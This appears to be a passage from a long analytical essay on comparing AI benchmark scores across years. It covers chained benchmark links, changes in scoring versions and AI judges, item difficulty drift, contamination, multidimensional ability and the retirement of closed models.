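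In the medical test, most questions that only some strong systems answer correctly are sound, while most of those that every system fails are suspect. Removing the 125 suspect questions raised each model's score by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except for breaking one tie. For a model scoring 87%, the gain is about 0.3 logits. Wrong answer keys can distort the scale even when they barely affect the ranking. The auditor was an AI system and may share some of the tested models' mistakes, so doctors still need to check its flags.

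### Errors add up along a chain

Short-lived benchmarks mean that a comparison across several years needs several links. Suppose it takes five, each with a standard error of 0.10 logits. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the whole chain is

0.10 × √5 = 0.22

If the benchmarks have a slope of 1, that is about five months of progress for the leading systems, which Ho and colleagues estimate improve by 0.55 units a year. Systems released several years apart would still be ranked in the right order, but systems released a few months apart might not be.

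Getting each link's standard error down to 0.10 logits takes a fair amount of data. If one system scores 50% on two tests of 100 questions, chance alone gives the link a standard error of 0.28, so the link needs eight such systems. If the systems score 98% on the older test instead, the link needs 55. Systems also have particular strengths and weaknesses, which add error. The Rosetta Stone model typically misses a score by ten percentage points, or 0.4 logits in the middle of the range. With errors of that size on both tests, the link needs 32 systems even at 50%.

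Faster saturation makes a chain less accurate. If benchmarks lasted half as long, covering the same period would take twice as many links, and each link would have about half as many bridging systems. Each change would raise the total error by a factor of 1.41, so together they would double it, from 0.22 to 0.45.

Errors in the same direction add up. If the model overestimates the difficulty of every new benchmark by 0.10 relative to the one before, the total after five links is off by 0.50. Adding more systems reduces the random errors but leaves this one unchanged. Real benchmark data form a network with many paths, which also helps mainly with random errors. A test with questions ranging from very easy to very hard helps more, because it can link systems released several years apart without relying on the short-lived tests between them.

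## What happens when the scoring rules change?

Old and new scores on the same benchmark can also stop being comparable, because testers often change the scoring without changing the benchmark's name. When Artificial Analysis ran SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its grader used to stop each program after 60 seconds, so a correct program that took two minutes failed. In September 2026 the company raised the limit to 300 seconds, and the same program would now pass.

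A score therefore belongs to a scoring version, meaning a particular combination of question set, grading rule, judge and test software. Tools, computing budgets and the weights in an index can change too. Four of the six cases below come from Artificial Analysis's published version history. The FrontierMath case comes from Epoch AI, and the case about Android Bench, Google's test of Android programming, comes from Android Developers' *Changelog*.

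| What changed | Case from 2026 | How to re-score an old system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | FrontierMath, June: 135 problems corrected, 12 removed | Grade saved answers again if only the key changed, otherwise run it again |
| Grading rule | SciCode, September: time limit raised from 60 to 300 seconds | Grade its saved programs again |
| AI judge | Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests, August: one new judge replaced three old ones | Judge its saved answers again |
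| Test software | Android Bench, July: moved to a framework called Harbor | Run it again |
| Tools and budget | GDPval-AA, a test of office work, June: more software available, limit raised to 250 turns | Run it again |
| Weights in an index | Intelligence Index, October: weight of GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, cut from 10% to 5% | Recalculate |

Changes to grading are the easiest to correct for. If a tester has kept a system's answers, it can regrade them, and any difference between the old and new scores comes from the grader. Artificial Analysis did this in November 2026 for every model on CritPt, a physics test, after the test's creators improved the grading. New software, tools or budgets change the answers, so regrading old answers can't correct for them.

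Scoring rules often change in several ways at once. The June revision of GDPval-AA also introduced a panel of three AI judges and moved the zero point of the rating scale, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the extra turns helped.

Testers can also score the same benchmark differently at the same time. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, gives each system the original PDF and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge the answers. Artificial Analysis uses the same 100 tasks but supplies extracted text and page images, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. It warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

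### Linking two versions of one test

The fix is to treat each scoring version as a separate test and link the versions through systems scored under both. Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, were scored on the old version of a test. The table shows two revisions the tester might have made.

| System | Old version | After revision 1 | Change in logits | After revision 2 | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
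| P | 40% | 50% | +0.41 | 50% | +0.41 |
| Q | 60% | 69% | +0.39 | 60% | 0 |
| R | 80% | 86% | +0.43 | 70% | −0.54 |

Revision 1 raises each system's score by about 0.4 logits, although the gains in percentage points differ (10, 9 and 6). The new version is easier by that amount, so an analyst can subtract 0.41 from the logit of any new score to get its equivalent on the old version. For example, a new system that scores 75% on the new version would have scored about 67% on the old one.

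Revision 2 helps the weakest system and hurts the strongest. The average change is close to zero, so an analyst who corrects only for a constant shift would treat the two versions as about equally hard. Two more systems have each taken only one version. S scored 72% on the new one, and T scored 78% on the old one. With a constant shift, S's score converts to about 73% on the old version, which ranks S below T. But S beat R on the new version, and R beat T on the old one, so S should rank above T.

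The slope has changed as well as the difficulty. A straight line fits the three systems well:

new logit = 0.20 + 0.47 × old logit

The new version separates systems about half as sharply as the old one. By this line, S would have scored 83% on the old version, above T. A model that gives each version its own difficulty and slope makes this correction automatically.

Three systems are barely enough to detect such a change. P's logit rose by 0.94 relative to R's, but if each version has its own 100 questions, luck alone gives that figure a standard error of 0.44. Regrading saved answers instead makes the comparison much more precise, because most of the luck then affects both scores equally. As with any link, the systems also need to differ in capability, so re-scoring only the leaders would reveal almost nothing about the slope.

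Epoch AI's capabilities index lists the old and corrected FrontierMath problem sets as separate benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the old set's final error rate at 43% for the three easier tiers, up from the one-third flagged in the first review. The index divides old scores on those tiers by 57%, the highest score Epoch AI considers possible, so an old score of 40% becomes 70%. On that basis, the corrections could account for about 30 of the 54 points the record gained between the end of 2025 and September 2026, rather than the 20 implied by the first review.

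According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch AI also ran some existing models on the corrected version, so it can compare the same models' scores on both versions. But when a model has both scores, Epoch AI puts only the new one into the index, presumably to avoid counting nearly the same problems twice. The index therefore connects the two versions only through other benchmarks and leaves out the most direct evidence of how they differ.

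### When a whole index changes

An index that averages several tests changes its scale whenever the tester replaces a test or changes a weight. When version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index came out in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. In August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5 led with 63. By the end of October, its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58. This drop doesn't show that the best systems had got worse, because the index went through eight versions between June and November.

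Such revisions can change the gaps between models as well as the scores themselves. In the October version, the gap grew from 3 points to 12 between the leader and the best model from the open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
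| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These three tests account for about 8.5 of the 12 points, and none was in the previous version in its present form. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming and system administration that stayed in the index. Someone who cares mainly about that kind of work could reasonably weight the tests differently and get a different winner.

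A straight-line conversion from the old index to the new one would not describe this revision either, because it would widen every gap by the same factor. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Those gaps grew by factors of about 1.5 and 2, while the gap between Claude and Kimi grew by a factor of about 4, so the new index measures a different mixture of abilities.

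### Chain-linking, and a scale built from single tests

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a December 2026 paper on how fast AI models lose their market value, needed one measure of capability for models sold since 2024. It takes its data from monthly snapshots of Artificial Analysis's results and handles the revisions in two ways.

The simpler way is chain-linking, which economists also use for price indices when the basket of goods changes. The paper fits this equation to all the snapshots together:

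log(index score) = effect of the system + effect of the snapshot

This is the cricket equation with only the ability and the year effect kept. Suppose the systems that appear in both of two successive snapshots typically drop from 50 to 40. The second snapshot then has a multiplier of 0.8, and a new system that scores 48 in it counts as 60 on the earlier scale. The method detected changes of scale in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026. Four of these fit revisions that Artificial Analysis lists, allowing for the delay between snapshots. The one in October 2025 matches no listed revision, so a published version history may be incomplete.

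Chain-linking assumes that a revision multiplies every system's score by the same factor. The revision to version 5 badly violates that assumption. It widened a 3-point gap to 12 points, which a common factor could do only by quadrupling every score.

The paper therefore relies mainly on a scale built from the separate tests. Each scoring version of a test counts as its own item. To find the versions, the paper compares each test's scores in successive snapshots and starts a new version if two conditions hold:

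- more than half of the systems with a score in both snapshots have a different score in the second
- the median change is at least one percentage point

After dropping items with fewer than 15 systems, the paper has 40 items from 33 fields in the published results. It converts percentages to logits, standardises each item and fits

score on item = ease of item + slope of item × capability + noise

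This is close to the Rosetta Stone model, with noise estimated for each item. Systems scored under several versions link those versions on a common scale. The GPT-4o of May 2024, for example, has results on 17 items from 2024 to 2026. Using individual tests also limits the damage when an index is revised. The four tests that stayed in the Intelligence Index in October made up 40% of the old version's weight, and their results remain usable as long as their own scoring stays the same.

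Capability on this scale has a typical standard error of 0.12 units, where one unit is the standard deviation among the models with a price. The best systems gain about 1.03 units a year, so the error equals about six weeks of progress. The ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the chained index. Such a high correlation is partly expected, because both methods use results from the same tester and the systems range from very weak to very strong. If 0.99 is treated as an ordinary correlation, the two scales could still typically differ by 0.14 units for a given system, or seven weeks of progress.

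The rule for finding new versions has two weak points, the first of which is its threshold. When Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, with a new set half the size, scores on the test's own index fell by 2 points on average, but the median drop was only 0.6. A threshold of one point for the median could therefore miss the change, even though some models evidently lost much more.

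The rule's other weakness is that it works only if the tester updates old scores. If a tester applied a new grading method only to new systems, old scores would stay the same and the rule would detect nothing. Part of the Intelligence Index already works this way. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, rates systems by comparing their work in pairs. Artificial Analysis freezes each system's rating for the index on the day the system is added, so a later change of judge would not affect it.

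Artificial Analysis now uses separate indexes for the two purposes. It launched a Progress Index alongside version 5, which it describes as a scale that stays consistent over time and uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language models, is more cautious and does not convert scores between versions. He keeps a separate card for each version of the Intelligence Index, and a model without a version 5 total gets "N/A" even if it had a total under the previous version.

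### When the grader is an AI model

Many tests now use a language model to judge answers that are too varied for a simple program to mark. Developers replace these models as often as any others, and a new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how harshly twelve AI judges scored, using 2,377 student essays. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. The largest change was 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school unaware of the change could have mistaken it for a sharp fall in the quality of its students' writing.

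The usual check on a judge is its correlation with human scores, which barely reflects how harshly it marks. A judge that takes 100 points off every essay has the same correlation as one that takes off none. In the Portuguese part of the study, all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and the most lenient were 219 points apart. Averaging several marks from the same judge doesn't help either, because its harshness affects all of them.

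A shift in severity is the easiest kind of change to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three kinds in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had an older and a newer model from each of three families score the same research proposals, with flaws that human reviewers had identified.

| What changes | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores move by the same amount and the order stays | Calibrate the new scores |
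| Order | Some proposals swap places | Score everything again |
| Resolution | Most proposals get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

In the linking model, a change of origin is a change in difficulty, and a loss of resolution is a slope close to zero. The model can't represent a change of order, because no choice of difficulty and slope can make two proposals swap ranks.

Qwen's update mainly shifted the origin, making the new version about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. Mistral's update reduced resolution, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different and relevant assessment of each proposal, so a person reading a few of its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Gemma's update was harder to classify. The new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the fixed reference set of 48 proposals, but only 0.11 stricter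 on a broader sample, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

Even a good calibration corrects only the average. Zhang and Yang found that converting all old scores with one curve explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. This is a serious problem for someone choosing the best proposals. It probably matters less for a benchmark, where a score averages hundreds of verdicts and many individual differences cancel out. They would not cancel out if the new judge favored one system's style of answer.

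A judge's severity seems to matter less when the judge only compares an answer with an answer key. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge for three such tests, and most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. But the three tests were only part of the index, so scores on the tests themselves may have moved several times as much. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points on the index, nearly as much as the gap between first and third place in October. Some of that gain may come from a fourth test, which got a new grader and revised tasks in the same update.

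The tester can't always keep using the old judge. Artificial Analysis had to replace two judges in the first half of 2026 because their developers were withdrawing them, and one of Sunkavalli's twelve judges became unavailable halfway through the study. To get both the old and new judges' verdicts on the same answers, the tester has to collect them while both judges are available.

### Has the judge changed, or the system?

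A tester who replaces a judge knows when it happened. A change is harder to detect when a company tracks its product's quality with an AI judge run by somebody else. If the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or the provider may have changed the judge without saying so.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product by using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge keeps re-scoring these answers, mixed in with new ones. Since the answers and the human scores never change, the judge must have changed if the gap between its scores and the human scores moves.

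The remaining problem is deciding when the gap has moved by more than chance would explain. A common practice is to rerun a standard test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, on the most recent results every time a new one arrives. Each run is another opportunity for a false alarm, and in Li's experiments this practice raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. For each criterion, one gambler bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient, each starting with a stake of 1. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and a gambler who never borrows has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. With one criterion and two gamblers, raising an alarm when either reaches 40 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often anyone checks.

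A second set of bets tracks the product's scores. The method attributes a change to the judge if the fixed answers trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set number of items afterwards. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. If both have changed, it still reports only the change in the judge, because the product's scores can't be trusted until someone has dealt with that change.

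Li tested this on two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed the change in scores to the product. When the judge was instead given stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second collection of texts, where the stricter instructions had a larger effect, it identified the cause in all 240 runs.

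The fixed set can be small. Sunkavalli caught four of the five version changes by re-scoring just 20 essays, though detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. Calibrating the new judges against human scores removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays.

But the answers in the reference set have to resemble the ones the judge normally scores. Gemma's update looked nearly three times as large on the reference set as on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral judge was useless on research proposals but could still tell good work from bad when Zhang and Yang gave it computer code to review, so a fixed set of code reviews would not have revealed the failure.

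### Why cricket has an easier time with new rules

When cricket's authorities change a law, the new version applies to every player from the next match onwards. Most of those players have already batted under the old law, so analysts can use ordinary match records to compare the same players before and after the change.

AI tests do not produce such comparisons automatically, because testers usually score each system only once, close to its release. Suppose a tester adopts a new judge that adds three points to every score, and uses it only for systems released from then on. Those systems would appear three points better than they are, and no analysis of that test's scores could distinguish the judge's effect from real improvement. Comparisons with other tests might reveal the shift, provided their scoring had not changed at the same time.

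Unlike cricket scorers, testers can mark saved answers under any rule, including one introduced after the system produced them. This helps only if they keep the answers and actually mark them again. On the day Android Bench moved to its new framework, Android Developers added results for eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and archived six others, including Claude Opus 4.6.

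## Is a benchmark equally hard for every generation of systems?

A benchmark can become easier for newer systems even if nobody changes its questions, grader or software. The linking models assume this doesn't happen, just as cricket's correction assumes that a change in conditions affects every batter equally.

### Differential item functioning

Exam boards call the failure of this assumption differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Newer systems answer most questions better than older ones, but that is ordinary improvement. A question shows DIF only if newer systems gain more or less on it than their gains on other questions would predict.

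Suppose every question on a test has a slope of 1, and newer systems do better than older ones throughout.

| | Rest of the test | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Newer systems | 80% | 64% | 90% |
| Gain in logits | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.60 |

The newer systems' gain on question 1 matches the gain predicted from the rest of the test. Their gain on question 2 is 1.62 logits larger than predicted, perhaps because a popular website now explains the answer. An analyst who linked the two generations through question 2 alone would overstate the improvement by that amount.

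This check compares questions and benchmarks with one another, so it can detect one that drifts away from the others but not a drift that they all share. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for translated benchmarks, where a language may change the difficulty of the whole test or only of particular questions.

### Leaks, practice and specialisation

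Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmark scores can shift because of routine training, deliberate fine-tuning or accidental exposure to the test. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a system's training data, is usually accidental.

Suppose a system has memorised the answers to 10% of a test and does as well on the rest as it otherwise would. If it would have scored 10% without memorisation, it scores 19%, a gain of 0.75 logits. A score of 50% rises to 55%, a gain of 0.20 logits, and a score of 90% rises to 91%, a gain of 0.12. The same amount of memorisation therefore distorts scores on a hard test much more than on an easy one. It also brings weak systems closer to strong ones, so it changes the benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty.

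Developers can also train for a type of test without seeing any of its questions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They estimated each model's general ability and, separately, an ability specific to each of six benchmarks. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow a user's requests, was associated with 1.82 more units of the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 0.22 fewer units of general ability. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with 1.05 more units of general ability.

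Instruction tuning is a legitimate way to teach a useful skill, but if developers adopted it between two years, IFEval scores would improve more than scores on most other tests, and a link that relied on IFEval would overstate general progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some systems because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, they are further behind the leading companies than the index shows.

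Systems can also be good at different things. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the strength in software that Ho and colleagues noticed in Claude models appears in most generations, so a software test is easier for Claude than for an equally capable rival. It also finds that Claude models do worse on mathematics than their general index predicts, though this gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

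Specialisation can bias a link because the bridging systems determine how hard a new test appears. Suppose every system that took both an old general test and a new coding test is 0.4 logits better at coding than its general ability suggests. The coding test will look 0.4 logits too easy. A later system without that strength, tested only on coding, will then be rated 0.4 logits too low. If the test has a slope of 1, that error equals about nine months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

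### An audit of ten anchors

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined how much such problems affect a real scale. Zhu wanted to measure how fast the price of AI of a given quality fell between January 2025 and July 2026. The list prices of individual models fell by only 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Most of the saving comes from better models at similar prices, so the estimated fall depends on how much better those models are.

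Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 systems on 64 benchmarks, using an equation close to the Rosetta Stone model. Zhu first estimated the difficulty and slope of ten anchor benchmarks from the 480 systems with scores on them, then held those values fixed while estimating the other 54 benchmarks and the ability of every system. This method, called fixed-parameter equating, prevents a handful of scores on a recent benchmark from distorting the scale that links the eras. However, any fault in an anchor benchmark affects all the other estimates.

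To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from systems released before July 2024, at least ten from later systems, and enough variation among the later scores. Some barely qualified. HellaSwag, which tests whether a system can choose the sensible ending to a passage, had 97 early scores but only 10 late ones.

Zhu registered two tests for DIF in advance. The main one compares systems released before a benchmark's publication, which can't have trained on it, with those released afterwards. But seven of the anchors are older than nearly every system in the data. MMLU, for example, has 215 usable scores, none from a system released before it. The other test groups systems by calendar year of release and checks whether a shift between the groups improves the fit, after accounting for how scores flatten near the ceiling.

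| Anchor | Differs by release year? | Differs before and after publication? | Scores from before July 2024 | Main source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | Can't be tested | 177 | Developers |
| GSM8K | Yes | Can't be tested | 146 | Developers |
| WinoGrande | Yes | Can't be tested | 126 | Developers |
| ARC (school science) | Yes | Can't be tested | 123 | Developers |
| HellaSwag | Yes | Can't be tested | 97 | Developers |
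| GPQA Diamond | Yes | Can't be tested | 38 | Epoch AI |
| MATH Level 5 | No | Can't be tested | 34 | Epoch AI |
| OTIS Mock AIME | No | Yes | 21 | Epoch AI |
| METR time horizons (length of tasks completed) | Can't be tested | Yes | 11 | Other testers |
| WeirdML | No | Yes | 10 | Other testers |

Six of the nine anchors that the release-year test could assess behaved differently across release cohorts. Zhu considers this consistent with contamination, but notes that the cohorts differ in other ways too. A change in how developers ran their tests could also produce this pattern, since the last column shows that five of the six flagged anchors rely mainly on scores that developers reported for their own systems, and none of the other four do.

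The remaining anchors aren't clearly sound either, because all three that the publication test could cover showed a difference. That difference is also weak evidence of contamination, because the three benchmarks came out between December 2024 and March 2025, just after the first reasoning models, so the test partly compares reasoning models with earlier systems.

Other parts of the audit were more reassuring. Capability on Zhu's scale rises with release date and has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index, though Zhu admits that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. The scale is most precise for the leading systems, because testers run more benchmarks on them.

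### Why the order survived and the distances did not

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six flagged anchors. The 496 systems rated on both scales stayed in nearly the same order. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, which for that many systems still allows a typical shift of about nine places.

The price estimates changed far more. Zhu calculated the yearly fall in price in three ways because the capability estimates contain errors. The table gives each fall in natural logs and as the equivalent percentage.

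| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average of systems that came on sale in the same month | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Repeat the calculation with 20 random draws of plausible values | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

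Removing the six anchors lowers the estimate by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the treatments. Under the random draws, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the change is smaller and could be zero. Those draws don't depend on prices, so they weaken the estimated link between price and capability from the start. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

Two scales can rank systems in the same order but give different prices. For example, suppose system X sells for $1 and system Y for $2. A year later, system Z, which is better than both, also sells for $2.

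On one scale the capabilities of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. One unit of capability doubles the price, so Z would have cost $4 at the old prices, and the price of a given capability has halved. On another scale the capabilities are 0, 2 and 3. Two units double the price, so Z would have cost $2.83, and the price has fallen by 29%. Both scales rank the systems in the same order and place Z one unit above Y, so they differ only in the gap between X and Y.

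Much the same happened in Zhu's data. The average capability of the systems on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six anchors. But when Zhu treated the estimates as exact, the difference in log price associated with one standard deviation of capability fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48. A rank correlation can't detect this, because stretching or squeezing part of a scale leaves every rank unchanged.

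The effect of removing the six anchors doesn't prove that they were contaminated, because Zhu's own audit flagged them. Removing them also weakens the link between the eras, since they account for 707 of the ten anchors' 783 scores from systems released before July 2024. The new distances may therefore be no more accurate than the old ones.

### Do individual questions keep their difficulty?

An anchor's average can hide larger changes in its individual questions. *Growing Pains* estimates the difficulty of each question and, like Zhu, keeps those estimates fixed as new benchmarks are added. But its experiments add the benchmarks in random order, so they don't test whether questions stay equally hard from one generation of systems to the next.

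In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) made a more direct comparison by giving 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, to successive versions of two small models. Each version answered every question ten times, so a single lucky answer had little effect. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, a gain of 0.11 logits. If each question were equally hard for both versions, the success rate on nearly every question should have stayed the same or risen slightly.

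Of the questions whose difficulty reliably changed, 306 became easier and 254 became harder. For at least half of these 560 questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or more. The overall gain was small because these large gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Some of this is regression towards the middle, since a model that always gets a question right can only do worse on it. The change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which gained 1.6 points, also made some questions easier and others harder.

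The assumption of equal difficulty fails badly for single questions, but most of the failure seems specific to each model. Changes in Llama's results had a correlation of only 0.11 with changes in Qwen's, and Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law. Such deviations largely cancel in an average over thousands of questions and dozens of systems. A shift that many systems share does more damage to a link, but two pairs of small models can't show how common such shifts are.

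### Near-ties under a change of questions

Models from the same family do share some shifts in question difficulty. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favoured one of five model families, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for differences in ability. They re-scored the models on the half of each benchmark with the least differential item functioning (DIF), using weights that kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and re-scored models from another.

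Any shorter test will change some rankings by chance, so they also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix. The table covers pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed, low-DIF half | Near-ties reversed, typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
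| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of two models scoring less than a point apart was close to random. But the overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed.

The shifts were more than noise. A question in the top fifth for DIF with one set of owners had a 32% to 39% chance of being in the top fifth with the other set, compared with 20% by chance. But no family gained on every benchmark, and two AI annotators found no type of content that explained the pattern. Adjusting for ability in a different way reduced the excess reversals in the four affected benchmarks from 17–29 points to 8–23, so the exact size of the excess is uncertain.

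Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF half is the better test. A question that favours one family may measure a real strength of that family, and removing it would hide a true difference. They also grouped models by family, not by release date. Still, a one-point lead over a system from another year is unlikely to be more reliable than a one-point lead over a current rival.

### More than one kind of ability

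If families have different strengths, a model with several abilities should describe them better. With two skills, the equation becomes

logit(score) = a₁ × skill 1 + a₂ × skill 2 − difficulty

where a₁ and a₂ set how much each skill counts on that benchmark. Suppose one system is better at mathematics and another at coding. A single ability can't put the first ahead on a mathematics test and the second ahead on a coding test, so it treats one of those results as noise.

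Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for extra dimensions in the data behind the capabilities index. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it seems to measure general capability.

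The next component gives positive weights to tests that involve carrying out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five systems that score highest on it are all Claude models, while GPT-5 scores lowest. The component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it fits the later finding about Claude's strengths in software.

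The general component may be large because one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, which Epoch AI calls a "deep" world. Alternatively, in a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same either way. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not by itself make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

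If AI abilities rise together because developers choose to improve them all, a single scale works for comparing years only while developers keep doing so. If they put most of a year's effort into coding, coding tests would become easier relative to other tests, and the measured rate of progress would depend on how many coding tests were in the data.

Hardy and colleagues had enough data to compare several structures directly. They measured how often each structure predicted a higher chance of success for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The figure was 90% with a single ability and 95% with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. They reject the single-ability model but find that the general ability is strong and stable.

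Ranking the models by general ability alone correlates at 0.86 with the leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there, but only one model in the top 1% does. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the top of that leaderboard may be less stable than a ranking of the main commercial systems.

Scores on some tests hardly follow general progress. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on five benchmarks related to trust. Scores changed by 8 points on average between neighbouring generations, against about 2 expected from chance, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. Tests like these would make poor anchors for a scale of general capability.

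A single benchmark can also measure several abilities at once. The research institute Ai2 used its tool BenchMIRT to separate safety from general reasoning in the results of 100 open-weight models. HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, includes requests to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. Results on its copyright questions were much less related to safety than results on the other questions Ai2 examined.

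One extension of Epoch AI's index replaces general capability with four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit better than a single number does. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and its creators had to add assumptions before the fit produced a single set of skills. One assumption was that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last, which is a problem for a scale meant to measure whether newer systems are better. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed some older and smaller models differently.

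Each extra skill also needs its own link between the years. The benchmarks that best define the older question-answering skill have no results for leading systems after mid-2024, so the estimates of that skill for newer systems come mostly from the assumptions.

### How well one number does

A single number still predicts most scores well. Epoch AI compared how systems ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a system that does well at coding usually does well at mathematics too.

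These correlations are high partly because they cover a long period. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* explains that systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Two tests can therefore correlate closely across three years of releases and still differ on which of today's leading systems is best.

Specialisation is usually small compared with several years of progress. Epoch AI gives the example of a system with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. It does as well on mathematics as a typical system whose general index is five points higher, and five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

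## Can old systems be tested again under new conditions?

Many of these linking errors would shrink if testers ran old systems on the new tests. Donald Bradman can't bat in 2026, but an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run it again. Weights do not wear out, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* points out, so a re-run needs no correction for ageing. A tester can also repeat the test a hundred times to average out luck in single attempts.

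A re-run can still put the old model at a disadvantage because its training data ends earlier. A programming test that relies on a software library from 2026, for example, is harder for it than for an equally skilled newer model. A more serious problem is that the old model may be hard to obtain.

### Closed models disappear

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send questions to its servers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that developers announce a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stop serving it after 16. By the announcement, a leading version has a fortieth of its peak share of revenue, so developers have little commercial reason to keep it running.

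According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the oldest Claude model open to every customer of its own service in early December 2026 was Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Opus 4.1 had lasted exactly a year. (Some cloud companies that resell Claude set their own dates, so a few older models may survive there.)

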